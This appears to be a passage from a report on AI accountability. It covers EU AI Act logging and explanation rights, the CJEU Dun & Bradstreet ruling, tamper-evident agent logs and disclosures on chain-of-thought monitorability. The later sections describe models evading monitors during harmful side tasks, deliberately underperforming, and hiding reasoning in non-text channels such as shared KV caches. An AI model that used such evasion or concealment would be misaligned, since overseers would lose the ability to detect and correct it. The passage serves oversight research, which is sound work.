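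A detailed log of the software can still miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI, such as confusion over who is responsible for a decision. For example, if employees approved all of an AI agent's draft refusals without reading them, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls would look complete but wouldn't show that the human check had stopped working.

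*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) quotes Article 13 of the EU AI Act as requiring enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". For example, the provider of a credit-scoring agent might have to warn banks that the agent doesn't check whether the documents it retrieves are current.

Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) gives the wording of the right to an explanation. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the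 decision. Explaining the model alone would probably not be enough if, for example, a filter had replaced the model's answer.

EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The site's *Article 86* page lists 2 August 2026 as the original start date for Article 86. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it may be of little use until the postponed rules apply.

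None of these articles is likely to help the airline's passenger, because refunds aren't among the uses in Annex III. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI-driven decisions about them. *Article 86* gives them much less than that, and under paragraph 3 it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc expects it to have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

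### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained what the GDPR right requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that rated CK as not creditworthy.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company objected that it was protecting a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, because it had given CK a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting" without explaining how it arrived at the score. Vienna's city authorities then refused to enforce the decision, saying the company had already provided enough information, and CK went back to court.

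The operator had refused the contract because of poor credit, but the information CK had received indicated very good credit. The company's answer to the request therefore seemed to describe something other than the assessment that led to the refusal.

An expert for the Vienna court proposed that CK receive the personal data used, the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges within which that value would stay the same. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule had produced over the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

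The CJEU held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. The purpose is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. A complex formula or algorithm doesn't achieve this, and neither does a detailed description of every step. But a business can't use the complexity of the process as a reason not to explain a decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

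By the same reasoning, an airline couldn't satisfy the right by sending a passenger the model's weights, or probably even the full trace. Both might be accurate, complete and useful to an expert, but most passengers couldn't use them.

A business that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever it would reveal a business secret. The authority or court must weigh the interests case by case and can't deny the person all information.

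### Applying the ruling to the refund

Replay suits the kind of explanation the court suggested. The airline could rerun the case with different facts about the passenger and report that the agent would probably have approved a request made before the trip. But the reruns would show a change in the refusal rate, and the judgment doesn't cover systems that can decide the same case differently on two runs.

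Changing only the passenger's data also wouldn't reveal every fault. For example, it wouldn't reveal that the agent had applied last year's policy, because a policy isn't personal data. The airline could truthfully tell the passenger that an earlier request would have succeeded without mentioning that the current policy allows later ones too. An explanation of the principles actually applied should do better, because it would include the rule the agent used. If it also gave the rule's date, the passenger could compare it with the policy on the airline's website.

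The ruling could be more useful when the fault is in the agent's memory. The court treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet generated as personal data that CK could have a right to see. A stored note reading "High-risk customer" seems similar, so the passenger could ask for a copy and have the missing reason added. If the airline stored the agent's memories as vectors, a copy would be a list of numbers. The GDPR requires intelligible information, so the airline would presumably have to translate the vector, but no translation tool is reliable enough yet to guarantee a correct result.

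There are several reasons why the right might not reach the refund at all:

- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A court might not think a refused refund of a few hundred euros is serious enough. The contract in CK's case was worth even less per month, but the judgment doesn't discuss this threshold.
- The decision must be fully automated. If an employee reviews each refusal, the airline can argue that a person made the decision. That argument is weaker if the employee nearly always agrees with the agent. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision when another business "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's summary.
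- The airline may not have the information, since it can't give a court raw reasoning that only its supplier can read.

The right also doesn't specify what a business must log. An airline that kept no record of the policy page or the stored note will struggle to explain what its agent applied. It could describe how the agent normally works, but the agent may have worked differently in this case.

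### What an agent's log should contain

Casper and Mindermann give more specific advice in a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and governments in Singapore. Two of the report's ten principles concern records. *Auditability* means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and *legibility* means that people can understand it.

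For auditability, developers should log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These records would cover much of what an investigator needs to replay the refund, but not software versions or the state of the database. Developers should also record how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions, but software can't simply log this influence because finding it requires a test such as replay.

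Logs should also be tamper-evident. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which the companion report describes, ties each action to a chain of cryptographic evidence. A simple version gives every log entry eᵢ a fingerprint

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, H(eᵢ))

where H is a function that turns any data into a short code, and a changed input almost certainly produces a different code. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if someone edits the April change to the "high-risk customer" note, every later fingerprint stops matching. The airline could recalculate the whole chain to cover up an edit, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. The chain only shows that nobody has altered the log since then. It can't show that the log was complete or accurate when the software wrote it.

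Detailed logs create privacy and security risks. The record of the refused refund contains news of a death, travel dates, payment details and perhaps the passenger's earlier complaints. If the airline kept such records for every chat, they would be a valuable target for thieves. Casper and Mindermann cite Google's warning that logs become attack surfaces and need separate protection. Deleting logs early reduces the risk but can remove evidence. If the airline deletes its logs after six months, it can't properly investigate a complaint made in the eighth month. It could keep the text only until the deadline for complaints has passed, and limit who can read it before then. With the formula above, it could later delete an entry's text and keep only H(eᵢ), and an auditor could still check the rest of the chain.

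A complete log may still be very hard to understand, so legibility is a separate principle. One proposal in the companion report, the "Minimal Explanation Packet", combines a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and indicators of whether it complied with policy. This would be much easier to read than a raw log. But in the refund case, the indicator could well show that the agent complied, because it correctly applied the policy it had found. The packet would help only if it also identified the policy's version, or if the software checked the agent's decision against the current policy.

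An organisation can meet requirements for records and explanations by filling in every required field, yet leave out the one fact that explains the decision. Regulators could check for such omissions by asking an investigator to find planted faults using only the official records.

### What developers report about monitorability

Even a perfect log of a chain of thought is useful only if the text is informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats monitoring as a series of five linked conditions and describes what developers should disclose about each. It also compares these disclosures with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

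| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Current reporting by the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and complex reasoning requires it | Access to raw reasoning and architectural details for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial; Google DeepMind uses this scale |
| It reflects the model's computation | Results of several faithfulness tests, before and after post-training | Partial; none reports a full set of tests |
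| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial; tests and monitors differ |
| Reading it adds something | Monitors' scores with actions alone, reasoning alone and both | Full |

A model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, so checking it requires several tests. Planted cues can expose reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already chosen. Edits to the reasoning can show whether its content affects the answer, and paraphrasing can reveal information hidden in the choice of words.

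According to the proposal's summary, at least one developer has reported each item, so reporting all of them is feasible. The audit supports this only loosely, since four of the five items received only partial marks at best. Even the fully reported item is hard to compare across companies because they use different tasks and measures. A common test would make comparison easier, but the proposal leaves the choice of tests open so that developers can use the best available methods and have less opportunity to train for a particular score. For now, the figures are probably better for tracking one company over time than for ranking companies, and tracking works only if the company keeps its tests the same.

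Developers need to publish a monitor's scores with and without access to the system's reasoning, as well as the difference between them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful behaviour when it reads everything and 60% when it reads only actions, so the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. If the reasoning adds only 10 points a year later, the scores might be 70% and 60%, which would mean that oversight had got worse, or 90% and 80%, which would mean that actions had become easier to judge. With GPT-6 Astra, the gap narrowed because the score with reasoning fell and the actions-only score rose.

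These items come from 21 candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Training pressure on the chain of thought got the top score for informativeness but the lowest for whether outsiders could verify it, so it isn't on the list. Leaving it out is reasonable for a public report, but it means the disclosures would show a decline in monitorability without showing whether training caused it.

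Companies sometimes publish unfavourable results. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra, and Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", although it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. One argument for disclosure is that it lets a decline in monitorability damage a company's reputation. OpenAI's report drew heavy criticism, and a US senator publicly questioned its chief executive about the model. But OpenAI had released the model anyway, so concern for reputation alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

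The airline could use these disclosures to choose a model and decide how much weight to give its reasoning, but they wouldn't explain any particular refusal.

### Reporting what an architecture allows

Test scores describe a finished model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report on designs as well, including designs they haven't released. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, and makes three requests:

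- **Latent reasoning.** Companies would regularly report how much their architectures allow, with outside verification. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable points, as the measure.
- **Evidence.** Companies would share what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and outside experts would review the unredacted results and run their own experiments.
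- **Policy.** Companies would publish which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

Redwood includes internal prototypes because a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in development.

As evidence, Redwood proposes stress tests in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would begin with a simple instruction, then optimise the prompt, and finally train the model to avoid detection. The training matters because a model might deliberately do badly if it is only asked to avoid detection.

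Redwood also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning with its overall ability. For example, past models might have gained 6 points without written reasoning for every 10 points overall. A new design that gained 15 points without written reasoning for the same overall gain would probably be doing more of its reasoning outside the text. This comparison could detect changes that measuring depth would miss, such as training that teaches a model to use its existing layers better.

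The main objection to disclosing architectures is that they are trade secrets. Redwood accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Redwood responds that evaluators might not need to see the architecture. They could instead interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company's figures were false.

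That would protect secrets fairly well, but the number could be hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for a harmless reason, and Redwood could establish this only because the design is public. A single figure can also miss reasoning that agents share without text. For example, passing parts of one agent's KV cache to another could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth. So Redwood also wants companies to state whether agents exchange activations and whether shared memories are in text.

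*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarises an essay in which Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind call for developers to demonstrate that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. This would require more than disclosure, since a developer without that evidence would have to keep the older design.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is more cautious. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend publishing raw reasoning, because public scrutiny could push developers to "sanitize" it. This doesn't conflict much with the other proposals, which would give raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders. The brief also recommends, "all else equal", architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until interpretability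 methods offer similar insight. A developer could therefore adopt a looped or latent design that performs better or costs less and still follow the advice. Under the published policy Redwood asks for, the developer would have to state how much monitorability it was willing to give up for the improvement.
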